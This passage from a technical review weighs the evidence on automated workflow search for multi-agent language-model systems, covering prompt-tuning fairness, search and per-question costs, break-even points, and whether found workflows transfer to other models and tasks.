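Even where the gain is real, comparing a workflow with a single call doesn't show what caused it. Unlike the single call, the workflows had up to 20 calls per puzzle and prompts that an optimizer had revised over many rounds. On the directions puzzle, GPT-5.4 scored 10%, and its mini and nano versions scored 15% and 8%. When a much stronger model does no better than a small one, the problem may be an unclear question or answer format, which a better prompt could fix. The directions puzzle also wasn't among the 13 puzzle types on which design features predicted scores.

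Testing a tuned single call and a vote over several such calls would help settle this. Some of the evidence may already exist, because 2,078 of the workflows contain only the Sequential operator, and some of those may make just one call.

### What to hold fixed about prompts

How much a structure helps can depend heavily on its prompts. The table shows the gain from a more elaborate structure, in percentage points, before and after tuning both systems' prompts. The first four rows are Khattab and colleagues' results on development questions, and the last row is from Cai and colleagues.

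| Structures compared | Starting prompts | Tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5: comparing five chains of thought v. writing one | +15.0 | +2.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B: the same | +10.0 | +1.0 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5: two searches v. one | +0.5 | +6.4 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 2 13B: the same | +0.2 | +3.7 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro: four roles v. one call | +9.0 | +0.8 |

Most of the structure's advantage disappeared after tuning on GSM8K, and on HotpotQA with DeepSeek, so the extra calls seem to have made up for a weak prompt. The four-role pipeline still led the tuned single call by four questions out of 500, but it cost about six times as much to run.

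The two-search pipeline shows the opposite pattern. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-3.5 wrote second queries that hardly helped, and the pipeline found both needed articles for 38% of questions, compared with 36% for one search. After compiling, it found both for 47%. The second search was useful only once the model had good examples of how to write a query, so an engineer who compared the two structures using untuned prompts would have discarded the better one.

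The systems should have the same information about the task, including the answer format, and the same training questions to draw examples from. The wording of their prompts should still vary, because a query writer and an answerer need different instructions. The same prompt optimizer should tune each system, using the same kind of feedback. If the feedback for one system lists missing documents, the feedback for the other should too.

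The tuning budget also needs to match. A limit on tokens or dollars is fairer than an equal number of rollouts, which favours the pipeline because each rollout of a four-call pipeline uses four calls. The single call should go through the same tuning, and the report should give both systems' scores before and after tuning.

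## What a search costs and whether its result transfers

A search costs money once, before the workflow is put to use, and the finished workflow costs money on every question it answers. A cheap search can produce a workflow that is expensive to run, so a buyer needs to know both costs, but most score tables omit them.

### What a search spends

Most of the cost comes from testing candidates. If a search tries *R* workflows and runs each one *k* times on *n* validation questions, at an average cost of *c* per run, testing costs about

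$$S \approx R \times k \times n \times c$$

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, AFlow tested 20 workflows five times each on a validation set, which had 200 questions for MMLU-Pro. That makes 20,000 workflow runs if AFlow used the whole set and didn't stop early. The optimizer adds only a few calls per round.

The table gives token counts, in millions, for AFlow and BayesFlow with Qwen2.5-7B as the executor, along with the score of the workflow each search returned.

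| Benchmark and optimizer | AFlow input | AFlow output | AFlow score | BayesFlow input | BayesFlow output | BayesFlow score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 43.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 57.1 |
| DROP, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 15.9 | 73.5 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 78.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.2 | 7.1 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 32.4 | 57.3 |
| DROP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 19.7 | 75.5 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 76.5 |

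Yuan and colleagues label these counts as optimizer tokens, but 20 optimizer calls could hardly take in 38.6 million tokens, so the counts must also include the executor's tokens.

In the first row, BayesFlow used about a seventh of AFlow's input tokens. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, AFlow's search would have cost 2.5 times as much as BayesFlow's. In the third row, BayesFlow produced so much output that its search would have cost nearly twice as much as AFlow's.

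Yuan and colleagues attribute part of BayesFlow's saving to testing each workflow once instead of five times. But BayesFlow can try up to 100 workflows, which comes to 20,000 runs, the same as AFlow. A better explanation seems to be that BayesFlow's workflows use fewer tokens per run. Over 20,000 runs, BayesFlow's 5.3 million input tokens average about 265 per run, compared with about 1,900 for AFlow.

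Using more tokens in a search didn't guarantee a useful workflow, either. In the paper's main comparison, a single chain of thought with the same executor scored 53.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 43.2% for the workflow AFlow found in a 38.6-million-token search.

### What the workflow costs per question

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* lists the cost of running each method on the whole test set with GPT-4o-mini. The costs here are scaled to 1,000 questions.

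| Method | GSM8K | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, five samples | $1.20 | $1.50 | $3.21 |
| AFlow | $1.07 | $1.80 | $4.82 |
| OneFlow | $0.59 | $0.35 | $1.69 |

On HotpotQA, AFlow's workflow used 8,501 input tokens per question and OneFlow's used 1,559. AFlow's workflow cost about five times as much and scored 1.4 points lower, so OneFlow's is the better choice for any number of questions. On MATH, AFlow's workflow cost $3.13 more per 1,000 questions and was 2.2 points more accurate.

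OneFlow's search penalises cost, but its workflows aren't always cheaper than AFlow's. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the executor, OneFlow's workflow cost $4.33 to run on the MATH test set, while AFlow's cost $3.55.

### When a search pays for itself

Let *F* be the fixed cost of the search, including the designer's time. Let Δ*c* be the extra cost per question compared with the simpler method, Δ*a* the gain in accuracy, and *v* the value of one more right answer. After *N* questions, the net benefit is

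$$N\,(v\,\Delta a - \Delta c) - F$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even point:

$$N^* = \frac{F}{v\,\Delta a - \Delta c}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself. Δ*c* is negative when the workflow replaces something more expensive, and the search can then pay for itself without any gain in accuracy.

Suppose a company wants to replace a single chain of thought with an AFlow workflow for GSM8K-style problems. The token costs above imply GPT-4o-mini prices of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, the workflow costs $0.00107 per question. A single chain of thought should cost about a fifth as much as five samples, or $0.00024, so the workflow adds about $0.00084 per question (Δ*c*).

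GSM8K's validation set has about 264 questions. With AFlow's usual settings, the search makes 20 × 5 × 264 = 26,400 runs. If the average candidate costs as much to run as the final workflow, these runs cost about $28. Twenty optimizer calls at an assumed six cents each raise the total to roughly $30. If a designer also spends four hours at $80 an hour preparing the questions, writing the scoring function and checking the result, *F* is $350.

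The size of AFlow's accuracy gain depends on which paper's chain-of-thought baseline is right. On GSM8K, AFlow leads chain of thought by 1.1 points in Zhang and colleagues' table and by 6.5 points in the table from *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*.

| Value of one more right answer | Break-even with a 1.1-point gain | Break-even with a 6.5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | never | 145,000 questions |
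| $0.10 | 1.3 million | 62,000 |
| $1.00 | 34,000 | 5,500 |

The smaller gain could also be due to chance. Its margin of error is about 1.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from slightly negative to 2.6 points, and the company can't rule out "never" in any row of that column.

The designer's time accounts for over 90% of the fixed cost here. Cutting the search tokens by 83% would save about $23, which pays for less than 20 minutes of the designer's time. Token costs matter more with expensive models. With GPT-5, searching and testing with AFlow on the financial task cost $901 in total.

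The company could also pay the designer to improve a single prompt by hand. Suppose this takes eight hours, or $640, and the prompt reaches the same accuracy while costing as much per question as one chain of thought. The search costs $290 less up front, but its workflow costs more to run, so the hand-written prompt becomes cheaper overall after about 350,000 questions.

These calculations assume that the workflow stays in use. If the company switches to another model and the workflow stops working well, it has to pay for the search again.

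### Moving a workflow to another model

Zhang and colleagues used HumanEval to test whether a workflow found with one model transfers to others. They ran one AFlow search with GPT-4o-mini as the executor and another with DeepSeek-V2.5, then ran the workflow from each search on four models.

| Model running the workflow | Found with GPT-4o-mini | Found with DeepSeek-V2.5 | Best simple or hand-built method |
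|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.7 | 90.8 | 91.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o | 96.2 | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 94.7 | 93.9 |

Each workflow did best relative to the other on the model used to find it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that different models need different workflows. The evidence for this is thin because the test set has only 131 problems. The largest gap between the two workflows, 94.7 against 90.8, is five problems, and the gap on DeepSeek-V2.5 is one. Most of the workflows' leads over the best simple method are also only one or two problems, so the table is weak evidence that the workflows transfer successfully to other models.

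A small test by Yuan and colleagues suggests that the ranking of workflows can change with the model. They took the eight best workflows from AFlow and from BayesFlow, which had been found with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the executor, and ran them on 100 MATH problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. BayesFlow's top workflow solved 74 problems and AFlow's solved 45.

The averages for the top one, two, four and eight workflows imply that AFlow's second-ranked workflow solved only nine problems, while those ranked fifth to eighth averaged 63.5, well above the top-ranked workflow. A company that changed models could therefore rerun the best few candidates from the old search on a fresh validation set. That would cost far less than a new search and might find a better workflow than the original winner.

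### Moving a workflow to other questions

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* and Zhang and colleagues' paper both test workflows on the benchmark used to search for them. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) includes a harder test, which runs AFlow's published workflows for mathematics and code with Qwen3 models on six other benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B, the workflows averaged 24.1%, compared with 27.2% for a single agent. With Qwen3-4B, they averaged 22.5%, compared with 21.4% for the single agent.

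Nearly all of the loss with the larger model comes from OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, where the score fell from 55.0% to 35.3%. On the other five benchmarks, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. With AFlow's workflow, the smaller model scored 40.6% on OlympiadBench, higher than the larger one, which suggests a problem with answer extraction rather than mathematics. Both the model and the questions changed in this test, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

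In *FlowMAS*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 kinds of reasoning task. They trained their system on examples from ten kinds and tested it on 5,000 questions from those kinds and new ones. With GPT-4o-mini, FlowMAS scored 85.0%, MaAS 81.6% and AFlow 75.7%. With Llama 3.1 8B the gaps were much larger, at 69.0%, 60.0% and 43.7% respectively.

The results combine ten familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones, so they don't show whether FlowMAS learned designs that work on new tasks or did very well only on the familiar ones. Reporting the two groups separately would show which. The table also has no single-call baseline.

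### Designing a workflow for each question

AFlow had to use one workflow for all 23 kinds of task, while MaAS and FlowMAS could choose a different one for each question. A new question has no reference answer to test workflows against, so most per-question systems train a workflow designer in advance on questions whose answers are known.

MaAS builds a workflow in layers. As *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) describes, a controller network draws the operators for layer $\ell$ from

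$$\pi_\phi(V_\ell \mid q, V_1, \dots, V_{\ell-1})$$

where *q* is the question and the *V*s are the operators in each layer. One of the operators means "stop". The cookie problem from GSM8K could get one chain-of-thought call and a stop, while a hard MATH problem might also get a debate. During training, the program runs each sampled workflow, adjusts the controller's probabilities according to the result, and uses written feedback to revise the operators. *RobustFlow* (2025) classes MaAS as a method that works per task, presumably because this training happens once for each dataset.

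ScoreFlow and FlowReasoner train a language model to write the workflow. ScoreFlow uses preference training, which makes the model more likely to write workflows that scored well than workflows that scored badly. FlowReasoner uses reinforcement learning. Neither method trains the models that run inside the workflow.

FlowMAS builds each workflow as a graph of operators, one step at a time. It trains its generator to produce each workflow with probability proportional to its reward, so a workflow with a reward of 0.8 should appear twice as often as one with 0.4. The generator can therefore produce several good workflows, whereas AFlow returns only one.

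The generator also gets rewards for unfinished graphs. One of these rewards measures how different the messages entering a call are. For two messages, it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are unrelated. This discourages redundant calls, but the reward would also be almost 0 when two solvers independently reach the right answer in similar words, even though voting relies on such agreement. Other parts of the reward, which measure relevance to the correct answer and final accuracy, may offset this.

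On HumanEval with Llama 3.1 8B, Wang, Liang and colleagues report that FlowMAS used 0.38 million tokens in training and 0.90 million to answer the test questions, while AFlow used 6.25 million and 13.7 million. The 13.7 million figure looks too high, because it comes to about 104,500 tokens per problem, or 20,900 if it covers all five trials, while the AFlow workflow in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* used about 4,700. FlowMAS may still use fewer tokens on the test questions, but probably by much less than a factor of 15.

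### Training the designer and the executor together

*MetaAgent-X* trains the executor as well as the designer. In the main experiments, one model does both jobs, first writing a workflow as a short Python script and then filling the roles inside it. When an answer is right, it is hard to decide how much credit to assign to the design and how much to the execution.

For each training question, the model writes four designs and runs each one four times. Each design's reward is the share of its four runs that succeed. The program then subtracts the average reward of the four designs from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the four rewards.

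Suppose four designs each run four times and succeed in four, two, two and none of those runs. Their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. The first design gets a score of (1 − 0.5)/0.35, or about +1.4, the middle two get 0, and the last gets −1.4. Training then makes designs like the first more likely and designs like the last less likely. If each design ran only once, a mediocre one could look excellent or useless by luck.

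For the executor, the program compares all 16 runs, eight of which succeeded. If every run contributes the same number of calls, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each successful run gets +1 and each failure gets −1. The separation of credit is therefore incomplete, since all four runs of the first design earn the executor +1 even if they succeeded mainly because of the design. Comparing runs only within the same design would avoid this, but the four runs of the first design would then provide no training signal for the executor.

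This arrangement, with four designs run four times each, scored 40.0% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. Eight designs run once each scored 33.3%. The difference is two problems, and the four-design arrangement used twice as many workflow runs.

Updating both roles at every step made training collapse, and the model began repeating meaningless tokens. Alternating between the roles every 30 steps gave scores of 44.8% on mathematics and 32.0% on code, compared with 36.7% and 25.2% for simultaneous updates.

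With Qwen3-8B, the full MetaAgent-X system averaged 38.3% over six benchmarks. A single agent scored 27.2%, or 29.1% after reinforcement learning on the same questions. MetaAgent-X was first trained on successful examples written by DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, and this step alone raised its average to 32.2%. The table has no single agent trained on DeepSeek's solutions, so it isn't clear how much of the remaining lead comes from designing workflows.

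### One workflow for the whole task

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*, tested whether a separate workflow for each question is worthwhile. They compared AFlow with ScoreFlow, using Qwen-Plus as the executor. Two columns below use a more generous measure, which counts a question as solved if any of five attempts is right. The attempts come from either AFlow's five best workflows or five runs of the best one.

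| Benchmark | AFlow's best workflow | Any of five workflows | Any of five runs | ScoreFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 90.3 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| GSM8K | 96.6 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| MATH | 82.9 | 87.0 | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| HumanEval | 99.2 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.9 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues argue that a few reusable workflows can cover at least as many questions as a per-question system. But a user could get the scores in the middle columns only by knowing which of the five answers is right. ScoreFlow's scores don't depend on knowing this, and its score on GSM8K is still the highest.

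The first and last columns are a fairer comparison, and they differ by less than 1.5 points on each benchmark. Including HotpotQA and MBPP, ScoreFlow leads on three of six benchmarks and AFlow on the other three, and ScoreFlow's average is only 0.4 points higher. On GSM8K, ScoreFlow used 28.3 million tokens for training and workflow generation, against 11.1 million for AFlow's search, though it used slightly fewer than AFlow on HotpotQA. So one workflow per task seems sufficient for benchmarks like these, where the questions resemble each other. The results on BIG-Bench Hard suggest that one workflow may not be enough for a mixed stream of tasks. A useful middle option to test there would be a simple classifier that sends each kind of question to its own fixed workflow.

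The paper's saving of up to 83% is in the cost of searching for a workflow that serves the whole task. Its system, SCALE, starts with a few ordinary AFlow rounds. After that, the optimizer predicts each new workflow's score from its code, and SCALE runs the workflow on only 1 to 3% of the validation questions. If the two scores roughly agree, SCALE keeps the prediction. Otherwise, it moves the score towards the test result.

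SCALE used 83% fewer search tokens than AFlow on MBPP, 77% fewer on MATH, 63% fewer on GSM8K and 54% fewer on HotpotQA. Its workflows scored 0.61 points lower on average.

The predictions alone were almost useless for ranking workflows. Their correlation with the full validation scores was 0.05, compared with 0.68 for the small tests and 0.52 for the combination. The 0.68 is surprisingly high, because the small tests use 1 to 3% of the validation set, which on HotpotQA is two to six questions. It may come largely from telling broken workflows from working ones. The comparison doesn't include a version that stops after the first few AFlow rounds. That version would be even cheaper and might do just as well, since Wang, Xu and colleagues found that test scores usually level off early in a search.

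### One search, many trade-offs

A single workflow fixes the balance between accuracy and cost, but users may want different balances. *MoFlow* (Lu, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that returns a range of workflows. The search measures accuracy, token use, the number of calls that must run in sequence, and the consistency of results across repeated runs and paraphrased questions.

AFlow's search tree stores one score for each workflow. MoFlow stores a set of possible outcomes at each point in its tree and discards an outcome only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining outcomes form the Pareto front. For example, MoFlow would keep a workflow with 90% accuracy at 5,000 tokens and another with 80% at 1,000, but discard one with 78% at 2,000.

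To choose from the front, a user gives each measure a weight, and the program returns the workflow with the highest weighted total without further model calls. In a search on software repairs from SWE-Bench Lite, the front ranged from a single repair step that used about 25,000 tokens to a four-step workflow with voting and repeated repairs that used 194,000.

The version of MoFlow that runs its candidates used 132 million tokens on AIME 2026 and 135 million on MBPP. The searches it was compared with averaged between 5.6 and 28.7 million tokens for each set of weights. At these averages, MoFlow uses fewer tokens only if someone needs at least about 5 to 24 different trade-offs, depending on the comparison. A second version predicts scores instead of running candidates and needs only about 3 million tokens, but its predictor was trained on data that the token-heavy searches had collected on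 the same six benchmarks.

Lu and colleagues compare methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs a set of workflows covers. MoFlow's two versions averaged 24.0 and 24.4, compared with 21.7 for the best competing search. The competing searches had to be rerun for each of 11 sets of weights, which gave them an advantage because each run received its weights in advance.

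MoFlow can also build a separate search tree for each question. Building 20 of these trees cost 0.6 to 0.9 times as much as building one tree for the whole task, but the resulting workflows used more tokens per question and were no better on the other measures. At that rate, building trees for 1,000 questions would cost as much as 30 to 45 task-level searches. This supports Wang, Xu and colleagues' argument for using one workflow per task.

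### Newer models and longer tasks

Wang, Liang and colleagues also tested Gemma 4 26B, an open model much newer than GPT-4o-mini. FlowMAS raised its average over six benchmarks from 79.1 with direct prompting to 86.9, a gain of 7.8 points. The gain was 10.0 points with GPT-4o-mini and 14.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. This pattern is consistent with the diminishing returns that Kim and colleagues found for agent teams. Some of the gain with Gemma may come from extra samples or better formatting.

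Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, are harder for a workflow to beat because they already plan and check their work within a single call. The MetaAgent-X experiments turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so they don't test this comparison. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but their main results compare searches with each other and have no single-call baseline.

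The clearest results for fixed pipelines with recent models are mixed. Using four roles added almost nothing to a well-prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while the expert pipeline for the financial task, which had the task's steps built in, easily beat a vote over GPT-5's answers. Task-specific steps give a reasoning model much more that it couldn't produce itself than a generic sequence of planning, solving and checking does.

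For long tasks with tools, the search usually changes the code around an agent and lets the agent choose its own steps. Testing is the main expense in these searches. For software repair, Lu and colleagues needed over 10,000 model calls just to test 11 workflows on 50 problems, with six runs of each. Their searches used only 20 problems, so each problem counted for five percentage points.

On the other hand, a completed task may be worth far more than a right answer to a school arithmetic problem. Suppose each completed task saves $50 of an engineer's time and a search costs $5,000. If the new harness costs no more to run and raises the success rate by 1.7 points, as the one from *Meta-Harness* did on TerminalBench-2, it saves an extra $0.85 per task on average, and the search pays for itself after about 5,900 tasks. But *Meta-Harness* measured that gain on the same tasks it used in the search.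 If the gain disappears on new tasks, the savings will not cover the $5,000.
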